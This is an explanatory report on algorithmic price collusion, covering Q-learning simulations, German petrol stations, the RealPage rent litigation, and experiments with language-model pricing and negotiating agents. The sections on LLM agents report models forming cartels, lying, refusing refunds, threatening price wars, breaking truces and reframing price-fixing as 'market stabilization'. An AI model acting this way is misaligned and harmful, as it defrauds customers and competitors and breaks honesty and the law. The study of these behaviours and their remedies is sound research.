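Q-learning is very slow. At middling settings, the programs needed 850,000 rounds on average to settle. If prices changed every hour, as they do on average at German petrol stations, that would take 97 years. Learning is slow because the method updates only one cell of its table at a time, and because a program has no stable behaviour to respond to while its rival is still choosing at random.

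Calvano and colleagues acknowledged this and pointed out that profits begin to rise long before learning ends. Firms could also train their programs in a simulation first. To see how much of that training would carry over, Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners. The index fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent, so most of what a program had learned applied only to its old partner. The index then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time. By contrast, Conjeaud and colleagues report that the Q-learning programs of Eschenbaum and colleagues did not collude outside their training environment.

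Frick tested whether a more modern method would be faster. His programs used neural networks, so each observed profit also changed the estimates for similar prices. In the same kind of market, some pairs reached high prices backed by punishment within 50,000 rounds, or nearly six years if prices change hourly.

The faster learning was less reliable. The average index was about 30 per cent, less than the roughly 40 per cent that sellers would reach by choosing prices at random. A one-round price cut was unprofitable in 36 per cent of Frick's tests. That share was no lower early in training, when prices were still close to competitive, so on its own it is weak evidence of collusion. The stronger evidence is that when the cut was unprofitable, the rival punished it and prices then recovered. Frick's experiment shows that collusion can emerge much faster than the original work suggested, but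 it does not show that this usually happens.

A firm also has to want such a program. Den Boer and colleagues argue that a rational firm might choose different software if doing so would let it exploit a slow learner during training, and Abada and colleagues found that more advanced algorithms earned more than Q-learning did, without colluding. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that Q-learning is important or widespread in real pricing. In the experiment *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), many people chose to use a pricing algorithm when given the option, but the researchers found only limited evidence that this increased collusion.

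### Different programs and different clocks

Simulations usually give every seller the same algorithm, a limitation that *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) identifies in almost all of the literature. Calvano and colleagues raised this problem themselves. Tacit collusion requires sellers to settle on compatible behaviour, which is probably easier when they learn in the same way. The unequal costs in their experiment do not address this problem, because both firms still used Q-learning.

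Most simulations also make both sellers change their prices at the same moment or take strict turns. In Conjeaud and colleagues' model, each seller instead changes its price at random times, and a parameter *q* sets the chance that the other changes its price at the same moment. At *q* = 1 the sellers always change prices together, and at *q* = 0 they change them independently.

The effect depended on what the programs could see:

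| Information about the rival | Effect of independent timing |
|---|---|
| None | High prices disappear |
| Its average price since the program's own last change | High prices emerge only if the sellers nearly always move together |
| Its current price | High prices persist |

A program that checks a rival's website or a public price register can see the rival's current price, so irregular timing offers little protection against collusion where current prices are easiest to observe. However, Conjeaud and colleagues conclude that concern about algorithmic collusion may be exaggerated where sellers lack this information.

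Their results are also relevant to petrol price rules meant to help consumers. Since 2001, Western Australia has required petrol stations to change their prices once a day, all at the same time, so that drivers can compare them. Most academic studies of this scheme, called FuelWatch, find evidence of higher prices and tacit collusion. Germany publishes petrol prices without requiring simultaneous changes, and research there has found that this increased competition. The two schemes differ in other ways too, but the contrast fits the simulations.

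### What happened at German petrol stations

Germany's price register also let researchers look for algorithmic collusion in a real market. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations, where AI pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations used the software, so they inferred this from the prices.

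The researchers looked for sudden changes in four measures for each station: how often it changed its price in a day, how quickly it reacted to competitors, how strongly it responded to the price of crude oil, and how strongly it responded to local weather (Clark and Ershov, 2023). They counted a station as an adopter if at least two measures had their sharpest changes within the same four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when suppliers were promoting the software.

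Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might buy the software when it already expects better business. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a sign of whether its headquarters was encouraging adoption. A decision at headquarters is less likely to reflect conditions at any one station. The estimate would still be wrong if brands that promoted the software changed their pricing policy in some other way at the same time.

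Clark and Ershov estimate that adoption raised margins, the gap between price and cost, by roughly 15 per cent. The rise occurred only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and by their estimate the increase was almost 40 per cent compared with markets where none did. An increase of that size would turn a margin of 8 cents a litre into about 11 cents. The size of this effect is less certain than its direction, since Ershov gave it as 30 per cent in a talk for the research institute MSI (2024).

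This pattern is more informative than the average because it is evidence against the software having raised margins only by predicting demand better. In that case, stations with no competitors and stations that were the only adopters in their markets should have gained too, but they did not. Where all stations adopted, they became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Frick adds that margins rose gradually over about two years, roughly as long as human managers have taken to learn tacit collusion in petrol markets. That is much faster than the Q-learning simulations would predict.

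These results fit collusion better than the obvious alternatives, but they do not show what the software was doing. The researchers say they know of no direct evidence of anti-competitive behaviour by any brand or software firm. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations used software from one supplier, a2i Systems, so competing stations may have shared a program. If they did, their high prices may not have come from independent learning. In Sweden, by contrast, only a handful of stations used AI pricing between 2021 and 2023, and their margins were on average somewhat lower with it.

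### Why the law looks for an agreement

If two fuel station owners agree by telephone to charge the same high price, they are colluding explicitly and breaking the law in most countries. If each watches the other's sign and independently decides not to undercut, the collusion is tacit and usually legal, even if drivers pay the same price. The main American statute, the Sherman Act, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, and its European Union equivalent, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, covers agreements and concerted practices.

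One reason for this is that tacit collusion is harder to prove than messages or meetings. High prices can also result from high costs or strong demand, and a court cannot directly observe the rule a manager uses to set them. A ban on tacit collusion would also leave firms unsure how to comply, since any sensible firm takes its rivals' prices into account.

Learning programs fit poorly into this framework. The ones Calvano and colleagues built made no agreement, so they left no evidence of one. Clark and Ershov conclude that a firm that decides on its own to adopt such software would not break competition law in most jurisdictions. The legal case against firms is much stronger when competitors give their data to the same supplier.

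### RealPage and the landlords' data

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026), a statement by the Illinois Attorney General, outlines the case against it. The lawsuit alleges that landlords gave RealPage non-public data, including the rents they actually charged, their discounts and which flats would soon be vacant. It also alleges that RealPage used these data to recommend rents to the landlords' competitors, and pressed its customers to accept the recommendations automatically.

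The programs in the Calvano experiment had access only to public prices and their own profits. Here, one company allegedly gathered confidential information from many competitors and influenced all their prices. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, in which the landlords (the spokes) can coordinate through the company (the hub) without speaking to each other. No program has to learn by trial and error that undercutting is unwise. In court, the landlords' decision to share their data is also closer to an agreement than two programs tracking each other's prices.

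Tenants began suing RealPage and about 50 large landlords in late 2022. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) describes a court filing of 15 October 2026 showing that a federal court in Tennessee had approved the settlements. They total $359,925,000, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The settlements cover people who rented homes in properties licensed to use RealPage's software between October 2018 and November 2025. The defendants also agreed to change their business practices but denied any wrongdoing. Because they settled, the court did not decide whether they had fixed rents.

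The US Department of Justice had brought its own case with a group of states. Under the settlement it proposed in November 2025, RealPage could train its models on confidential data only if the data was at least 12 months old, and could not use competitors' confidential data when recommending a rent. RealPage then argued that the deal left the states with nothing to sue over, which the states disputed, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Around the start of October 2026, the court refused to dismiss the case.

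Nine states, including Illinois, California and Tennessee, are therefore still suing to stop RealPage and its customers from sharing confidential information and cooperating to raise rents. Some landlords have settled. LivCor, owned by the investment firm Blackstone, agreed to pay $7 million and to stop using other landlords' confidential data to set rents. In a separate case brought by the District of Columbia, two more landlords settled for $9.3 million, according to Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*.

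### New laws, and the gap they leave

Some legislatures have acted without waiting for the courts. San Francisco banned certain rent-setting software in 2024. In 2025, New York State banned setting rents with software that recommends prices to landlords using information collected from several of them.

California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, regulates "common pricing algorithms" in all industries. These are methods that two or more parties use and that draw on competitors' data to influence prices. The law forbids using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and it forbids pressuring another firm into adopting the recommended price. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because a plaintiff's complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action by the firms.

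These laws cover shared software and pooled data. They would probably not cover two firms that each train their own program on public prices, which is the situation studied in the laboratory experiments.

Economists have proposed several ways to close this gap. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities demand the software from suspected firms and test it in a simulation of their market, which they could not do with a human manager. Clark and Ershov would also allow tests before firms use a program, and would flag any program that punishes price cuts in order to keep prices high. Brown and MacKay go further and recommend banning algorithms that set prices according to competitors' prices. Conjeaud and colleagues suggest adding random delays to price changes, though in their simulations this did little when programs could see a rival's current price.

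Each proposal has a drawback. A ban on responding to competitors would block some harmful punishments, but it would also stop a shop from automatically matching a rival's discount. Tests avoid this problem only if they can distinguish punishment from ordinary price matching. A single response is not enough to do that, because an immediate price cut after a rival's cut is consistent with both. An examiner has to follow the programs for longer, as Calvano and colleagues did, to see whether prices stay low or return to their old level after the undercutting stops. Even then, the result may depend on which rival the examiner simulates, because much of what these programs learn is specific to the partner they learned with.

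## Do sellers run by language models collude?

The main practical obstacle to the Q-learning results was the time the programs needed to learn, and language models remove it. Their training data already include textbook accounts of competition, and a firm can use one by giving it a page of written instructions. Such agents can reach high prices within a few dozen rounds. They can also write to their competitors, which makes explicit collusion possible. They write down reasons for their prices, which researchers can read and alter.

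### Two instructions and the threat of a price war

Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer ran what they call the first experiment on whether pricing agents built on language models collude without being told to. Garra (2026) describes their design in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* and repeats part of it with a newer model.

Fish and colleagues used the two-seller market of Calvano and colleagues. A separate copy of GPT-4 set each seller's price for 300 rounds. Each copy was given its seller's costs and a price ceiling, and after each round it received both prices and its seller's sales and profit. It was not told how demand depended on price, and it could not send messages. Because a language model keeps no memory between calls, each copy also wrote "plans and insights" that it received in the next round, along with the last 100 rounds of market history.

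The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, P1 and P2, both of which told the agent to maximise long-run profit. P1 also told it to avoid anything that undermined profitability. P2 encouraged it to explore, including with risky or aggressive prices, and stated that pricing below a competitor can increase sales. Neither version mentioned collusion, retaliation or coordination.

In 21 runs each, P1 and P2 both led to prices above the competitive level in the last 50 rounds. Prices were much higher under P1, sometimes higher than a monopolist would charge. The agents under P1 already had the information that lower prices bring more sales, so P2's hint about undercutting added nothing new. The wording seems to have changed which considerations the agents acted on.

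In their notes, agents often wrote about avoiding a price war, especially under P1. A model's written reasons may not be what determines its choice, so Fish and colleagues tested the link directly. They returned finished runs to an earlier round, replaced an agent's notes with text expressing concern about a price war, and ran the market again from there. The agent then set significantly higher prices than it had originally. When the replacement notes were about undercutting, it set lower prices.

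They also estimated how each price depended on the previous round:

price now = constant + γ × own last price + δ × rival's last price + error

If δ were 0.3, for example, the agent would cut its price by 3 cents after its rival cut by 10 cents. Both γ and δ were positive, so agents followed their rival's price cuts and increases, and the effect faded gradually. Both coefficients were larger under P1. This pattern fits punishment and reward, but also ordinary price matching, so the altered notes are stronger evidence that the prospect of retaliation kept prices up.

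Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese open-weight model, and confirmed that the wording of the instructions matters, but found less collusion. Under P1, 76 per cent of runs ended above the competitive price and about 5 per cent above the monopoly price. Under P2, only 29 per cent ended above the competitive price, and the average price was below it. High prices under both instructions may therefore be specific to GPT-4 and some other models, although Fish and colleagues report that their main findings also held for newer models.

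### Agreements in private and matching in public

In Anthropic's pricing game of August 2026, three to eight seller agents bought at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they could message each other privately, they began colluding almost at once. In the first round one agent told the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

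Anthropic then removed every direct channel between the agents. They still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an agreed minimum. Sellers with identical costs would also charge identical prices under perfect competition, and Anthropic did not publish how far these prices were above cost.

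Anthropic links the result to correlated behaviour, in which many agents make the same choice because they share a model and similar instructions. If several copies of a model independently conclude that a price war is pointless, they can avoid one with little communication.

### Cartels among simulated vending machines

Agents have more freedom in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses. Each agent manages a vending machine at the same location, buys stock from suppliers, sets prices, and can email or trade with the other agents. Customers nearly always choose the cheapest option. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel there that raised the price of bottled water to $3.

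Anthropic traced this and other misconduct, such as lying and refusing to pay refunds, to two kinds of training. One taught the model business skills, and the other taught it to resist exploitation by hostile agents. Anderson reports that the behaviours disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Claude Opus 4.8.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that no longer lied or sought power over competitors but still joined cartels, though less often than its predecessors. In one case it considered whether it might be reported for collusion, decided that the simulation allowed it, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent. It also threatened competitors with a price war if they did not return to the agreed price.

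The new model was also easier to cheat. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had and accepted supplier prices about twice as high. One would expect this if training against hostile agents had taught useful caution as well as misconduct, although the two models may have differed in other ways.

The improvement did not carry over to Anthropic's next release. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena runs in which Claude Fable 5 started every cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never accepted them. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap this large would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally prone to collude. Fable 5 also sent other agents about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8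 did, but the share of its emails that proposed coordination was more than twice as high too.

Early in one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". It later considered proposing an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". The models often recognised that they were in a simulation and used this to justify their conduct, so the runs may not show how they would treat real customers.

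Many of these cartels did not last. An agreement gives agents a target price, but they still need a reason to keep to it. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of a later contest in which all the agents bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then immediately set its own price at $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin to become the cheapest seller. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 joined or proposed similar schemes and broke 11 truces, while GPT broke two and the Chinese model Kimi broke one.

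### When sellers differ in patience or information

Competing firms may use different models, give them different goals and see different data. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, ask whether collusion survives such differences. They begin with a model in which two sellers face the same demand:

sales = *a* − *b* × own price + *d* × rival's price

Both sellers use the grim trigger, so the first drop from the agreed high price to the competitive price ends the agreement permanently. A seller's patience is the value today, between 0 and 1, of one unit of profit in the next round.

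For example, if *a* = 10, *b* = 2, *d* = 1 and each unit costs 1, the competitive price is 4 and the joint-monopoly price is 5.50.

| Agreed price | Profit per round if both keep to it | One-round profit from dropping to 4 | Patience needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.50 | 19.25 | 19.50 | 0.17 |
| 4.90 | 19.89 | 20.70 | 0.30 |
| 5.50 | 20.25 | 22.50 | 0.50 |

At 5.50, a seller that cheats gains 2.25 now and then earns 18 a round instead of 20.25, a loss of 2.25 in every later round. That loss outweighs the gain only if the seller's patience is at least 0.5. The less patient seller limits what the pair can charge. If one seller has a patience of 0.8 and the other 0.3, the impatient one would cheat at 5.50, and the highest price both would keep to is 4.90. Their average patience is 0.55, and two sellers that each had that patience could keep to the monopoly price.

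Unequal information has a similar effect. If one seller cannot reliably tell when the other has cut its price, it cannot reliably punish the cut. The other seller then risks less by cheating, so it must be more patient to keep to the agreement.

Keppo and colleagues tested these predictions with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. They set each agent's patience by telling it how far ahead to maximise profit, and they varied how much of its competitors' past prices it could see. They also confirmed that the agents could find the monopoly and competitive prices to within 5 per cent when each was appropriate.

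| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data, one with less | 7% |
| One patient agent, one trained Q-learning program that no longer adapts | 2% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program still learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
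| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in patience and information each cut the price rise by more than half. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program cut it to 8 per cent if the Q-learning program was still learning and to 2 per cent if it was not. No such pair reached lasting collusion within 1,000 rounds. Keppo and colleagues suggest that a Q-learning program cannot interpret the price signals a language model uses to establish cooperation.

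Pairing models of different sizes had almost no effect on the final price, but the agents took much longer to settle. The larger model, with 32 billion parameters, led by setting a high price, and the smaller one, with 14 billion, followed.

The rise from 22 to 36 per cent with a third seller need not mean that three agents colluded more tightly than two. More sellers should make collusion harder, but a third seller also lowers the competitive price and raises the price a monopolist would choose. In the market of Calvano and colleagues, the monopoly price is 31 per cent above the competitive price with two sellers and 46 per cent above it with three. The three agents also took longer to coordinate.

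Keppo and colleagues count stable prices above the competitive level as collusion without establishing what sustains them, arguing that high prices harm customers whatever the cause. This definition is reasonable for measuring harm, but a regulator choosing a remedy would still need to know whether the prices depend on threats of punishment.

### The model and the way a firm uses it

Simply mixing models from different companies is a much less dependable protection. *Who Leads and Who Collects* reports an experiment with four sellers that used the cheapest versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek, with reasoning set to a minimum. The experiment tested 11 combinations, running each one 20 times for 200 rounds. The agents received a shortened version of P1 and could not communicate.

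Four sellers have a strong reason to undercut one another. At the joint-monopoly price of 2.05, each earns 0.20 per round. If one cuts its price to 1.50 and the others keep theirs at 2.05, it earns 0.34 and they earn 0.08 each. Even so, four Claude sellers reached 79 per cent on the collusion index and four Gemini sellers reached 72 per cent. Four DeepSeek sellers reached only 24 per cent. Four GPT sellers gained nothing, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away.

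These results qualify Keppo and colleagues' finding that a fourth seller weakens collusion. They tested a DeepSeek model, and DeepSeek also colluded weakly in the four-seller experiment. Anthropic's agents agreed on minimum prices in groups of up to eight when they could talk. Adding sellers may generally weaken collusion, but the number needed to end it evidently depends on the model and on whether the sellers can communicate.

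On average, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than markets with a single model. Adding Gemini tended to raise profits, because it opened with the highest price and kept its price high. Adding Claude tended to lower them, because it opened lower and followed its rivals' price cuts. The market with one seller running each model was the only mixture significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. In any combination, two GPT sellers were enough to stop prices from settling.

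The sellers that raised prices did not profit most. DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini's competitors priced a few cents below it and took many of its customers. Once the market had settled, Gemini responded only about one time in five when a competitor undercut it again. A law that punished whichever firm led price increases would miss the firms that gained the most.

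*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) shows that even the same model can compete or keep prices high, depending on how a firm sets it up. The paper's main market is more competitive than the others because the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. A seller can take the whole market by undercutting its rivals by a cent, so economic theory predicts prices close to cost, and most conventional learning programs eventually set such prices.

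In one set-up, the agent saw the full recent price history, including its rival's prices, and chose one price every round. Two such agents kept prices well above cost even in this market. In another set-up, the agent saw a summary of how its own past prices had performed. Every 25 rounds it assigned a probability to each possible price, and a program drew the actual prices from those probabilities. Two such agents moved towards the competitive price, because each failed attempt at a high price made them favour lower ones.

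These set-ups differed in several ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of seeing a rival's prices. The results are still consistent with Keppo and colleagues' finding on unequal data and with Conjeaud and colleagues' simulations, in which high prices depended on what information the Q-learning programs received.

Sellers with different set-ups do not always compete harder. In some mixed markets, one seller repeatedly posted a very high price while the other learned to charge somewhat less. The first seller occasionally cut its price briefly to win customers, then went back to the very high price. Both sellers' prices kept changing but stayed above cost.

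Bichler and colleagues also found a reason for firms to adopt language-model agents that doesn't apply to Q-learning. The agents earned more than conventional learning programs by adapting while the slower programs were still experimenting. In the set-up that used summaries, they earned more by charging less, so a seller's higher profit was not a sign of collusion. Most of the advantage disappeared against programs that could work out what every alternative price would have earned.

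### Remedies that change the instructions or the incentives

The easiest remedy is to tell agents not to collude, but experiments have had mixed results. Keppo and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini responded to such instructions. In Garra's experiment, a warning lowered prices, though they stayed above the competitive level. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) reported that a written ban brought no reliable improvement.

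Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues studied a different form of collusion. Two firms chose how much of several goods to produce, and the market set the prices. In earlier work with this game, language-model firms had divided the market between them, each withdrawing from the good that its rival could make more cheaply. The researchers compared an unregulated market, a market with a ban in the agents' instructions, and a market with public rules and penalties.

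In the market with penalties, a published file listed the possible legal states of a firm, the evidence that would move it between them, the sanctions, and the ways to return to good standing. One program looked for signs of coordination in public market results. Another applied the listed sanctions and recorded each step in a log that nobody could alter. Neither program directly changed the agents' decisions, so the agents had to respond to the penalties themselves.

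Severe collusion occurred in 45 of 90 runs (50 per cent) without regulation and in 5 of 90 (5.6 per cent) with penalties. The average score on the researchers' scale of collusion fell from 3.1 to 1.8. The runs used models from OpenAI, xAI and Google, and mixed pairs colluded about as much as matching pairs.

A real regulator would find the evidence harder to interpret. When each firm makes the good it can produce more cheaply, the firms may be colluding, specialising sensibly or both. Penalising every such pattern could force firms into wasteful production.

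Garra tested two remedies that changed the sellers' situation. One reduced their profits by the damages they could expect to pay for overcharging, based on an economic model by Joseph Harrington. In that model, a fixed fine does not change the price a cartel eventually settles on, because the fine is the same however much the cartel overcharges, whereas damages grow with the overcharge. For example, a cartel that overcharges its customers by 300 and must pay three times the harm would owe 900 if caught. If its chance of being caught is one in three, its expected damages are 300, the full amount of the overcharge.

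With expected damages, prices under P1 came close to the competitive level, and the difference between P1 and P2 was no longer statistically significant. The simulation could calculate the overcharge exactly because it contained the true competitive price, which a court would have to estimate.

Garra's strongest remedy added another active seller, called a random entrant. Prices under both instructions fell below the competitive benchmark for a market with such a seller. This helps customers in the short run, but a regulator could not easily supply a competitor in every market, and firms might leave if prices stayed that low. Garra tested all three remedies on a single model and calls the evidence preliminary.

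Keppo and colleagues recommend limits on data-sharing and policies that keep a variety of pricing algorithms in use. Their results support the limits on data more clearly. Variety helped when one seller used Q-learning, but the mixed markets of Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek show that buying from different AI companies is not enough. Keppo and colleagues also say that merger reviews should consider whether a deal would give competing sellers the same planning horizon. Bichler and colleagues want regulators to examine what data an agent receives and how it sets prices, as well as its model and instructions.

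### Has it happened in a real market?

No published study has shown language-model agents colluding in a real market. Keppo and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that firms had adopted these agents for pricing too recently for large-scale public data to exist. The real-market studies reviewed in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, from October 2026, concern older pricing software. They include research on German petrol stations and a study by Musolff that found price patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion.

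Firms have started to use the technology, however. Anthropic let Claude set prices in a small real shop, and Delta Air Lines announced it was using generative AI to set some of its domestic fares. Some suppliers offer shop agents that prepare price changes for a person to approve. Human approval could stop an openly agreed cartel, but it would be less effective against tacit collusion, because an employee who sees one recommended price at a time has little reason to suspect that a competitor's agent is following the same pattern.

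## What happens when AI agents bargain for people?

When a shop posts a price, customers simply choose whether to buy. If both sides send agents to negotiate instead, the price depends on each agent's information and bargaining skill. Even if no sellers collude, the agents may miss a deal that would have suited both sides, one side may get nearly all the benefit, or an agent may agree to something its principal had ruled out.

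### Where agents already negotiate

Large companies already use software to negotiate with suppliers. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) notes that Walmart does so. Walmart's system dates from 2022 or earlier, before today's language-model agents. The trade news site PYMNTS reports in *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) that by July 2026 agents were negotiating supplier contracts and closing deals at scale. Companies still had to work out how much authority to give the agents.

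Most published examples of agents bargaining for individuals are trials or simulations. Anthropic let agents trade its employees' belongings in December 2025 and held a book swap the following year. Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace simulates customers' agents negotiating with those of businesses. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) mentions FishBargain, a bargaining agent that researchers tested with real sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace. In *When Agents Meet* (December 2026), Venkit, Wu and colleagues describe an assistant that contacts three dealerships to find its user a car for under $35,000. They work for Salesforce, which sells AI agents to businesses, and even they set this scene in the near future.

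AI agents have struggled to deal with people in real shops. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude made too many mistakes to run a small office shop successfully. Wall Street Journal journalists talked another agent into giving away its entire stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

### Why a deal that suits both sides can fail

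Suppose a buyer hopes to pay $500 for a product but would pay up to $1,000. The buyer's agent needs to know the upper limit to decide when to walk away. If the seller's agent also knew the limit, it could hold out for almost $1,000. The limit is private information, and the buyer's agent has a reason to make it look lower. The seller's agent has a similar reason to exaggerate the seller's costs. If both agents distort these figures too much, they miss a deal that the buyer and seller would both have liked.

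In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no set of negotiating rules can fully solve this problem. Their theorem concerns one buyer and one seller who each know only their own limit. The possible limits overlap, so neither side can be sure in advance that a deal is worthwhile. Under these conditions, no procedure can guarantee all of the following:

- The two sides trade whenever the item is worth more to the buyer than it costs the seller.
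- Each side does best by reporting its limit honestly.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider has to put in money.

The standard example, which Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed in the same year, shows how large the loss can be. The buyer's value *v* and the seller's cost *c* are each equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The buyer submits a bid and the seller an asking price at the same time. If the bid is at least as high as the asking price, they trade at the price halfway between the two.

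Honesty is not stable under these rules. If the seller always asks for its true cost, a buyer that bids *b* gets a deal with probability *b* and pays ¾*b* on average when it does, so its expected gain is *b* × (*v* − ¾*b*). This is highest when *b* is two-thirds of *v*, so a buyer with a value of 0.9 should bid 0.6. Compared with bidding 0.9, it loses some deals but pays less for the rest, and its expected gain rises from about 0.20 to 0.27.

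The seller has the same incentive to ask for more than its cost. In the equilibrium where both sides follow straight-line rules, the rules are:

buyer's bid = ⅔*v* + 1/12

seller's asking price = ⅔*c* + 1/4

The bid reaches the asking price only if *v* − *c* is at least 1/4.

| Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Bid | Asking price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.32 | Trade at 0.52 |
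| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.52 | Trade at 0.57 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.58 | No trade, although a deal was worth 0.20 |

To find the average loss, let *d* be the gain from a deal, *v* − *c*. Its probability density is 1 − *d* for gains between 0 and 1. If every worthwhile deal went ahead, the average gain would be the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. Since only deals worth at least 1/4 happen, the integral starts at 1/4 and comes to 9/64. The two sides therefore get about 84 per cent of the possible gains. They miss 7 out of every 16 worthwhile deals, but those are the least valuable.

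Myerson and Satterthwaite also showed that no other procedure does better on average in this example. An outsider could give both sides a reason to be honest by charging the buyer the seller's asking price and paying the seller the buyer's bid, because neither side's own number would affect the price it pays or receives. However, the outsider would have to cover the difference on every deal. This would cost 1/6 on average, as much as the deals are worth.

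The theorem already assumes that both sides reason perfectly, so more capable agents would still face this result. To avoid it, they would need some way to prove their limits or bind themselves to act honestly.

### Fifteen thousand negotiations between five models

In December 2026 Yale University publicised an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations between five leading AI models (Newsroom America, *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks*, 2026). The description matches the experiment that Bergemann and colleagues, most of whom work at Yale, published in April. All five models date from 2025, so the results come from systems well behind the current ones.

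Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 products from Craigslist and Amazon. Each agent knew only its own price limit. The seller posted a price, and the two sides then had up to ten rounds to exchange messages and formal offers. A deal that suited both sides was possible for 400 of the products. The table gives the results for those 400, averaged over all opponents. "Share" is the part of the available gain that a model kept when it reached a deal.

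| Model | Deals as buyer | Share as buyer | Deals as seller | Share as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98% | 47% | 96% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 45% | 92% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94% | 34% | 95% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94% | 35% | 92% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 24% | 95% | 58% |

The agents closed a far larger share of the worthwhile deals than the buyer and seller in the Chatterjee–Samuelson example, who closed only 9 in every 16. This is consistent with the theorem. The price limits in the experiment usually left a lot of room for a deal, and language models may not exploit their private information as fully as the bargainers in the theory do.

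The models differed much more in how they split the gain. When selling, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. o3 then conceded faster than any other seller, so it still closed most deals. As a buyer, it conceded most slowly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, negotiated for the fewest rounds, and ended up with the smallest share and the fewest deals.

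Bergemann and colleagues conclude that an accommodating buyer reveals what it is willing to pay before the seller has to find out. This explanation is plausible and fits a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations in which more patient buyers paid less. But the five models differed in several habits at once, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of any one habit. Toughness also had a drawback for one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave ground most slowly as a seller and had the lowest deal rate in that role.

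Training can push an agent towards winning a larger share of the gain or towards closing more deals. Bergemann and colleagues first trained two small models to imitate a stronger model's negotiations, which roughly doubled their share but lowered their deal rate. Reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1 then raised the deal rate but reduced their share somewhat. The researchers blame their scoring, which did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal.

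Newer models show a similar pattern when the other side is willing to deal. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) tested 18 models that each ran a simulated business for a year. Every model reached agreement in at least 96 per cent of the negotiations it finished with honest suppliers, but the share of the bargaining range it kept varied from 60 per cent for Kimi K2.6 to 81 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. The deal rate excludes the about 11 per cent of negotiations that the models started and never returned to. The models also bought little from the toughest suppliers.

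A stubborn opponent can stop nearly all deals. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), GPT-5.4 closed fewer than 7 per cent of deals with a seller that refused to make concessions.

### Do tone and instructions matter?

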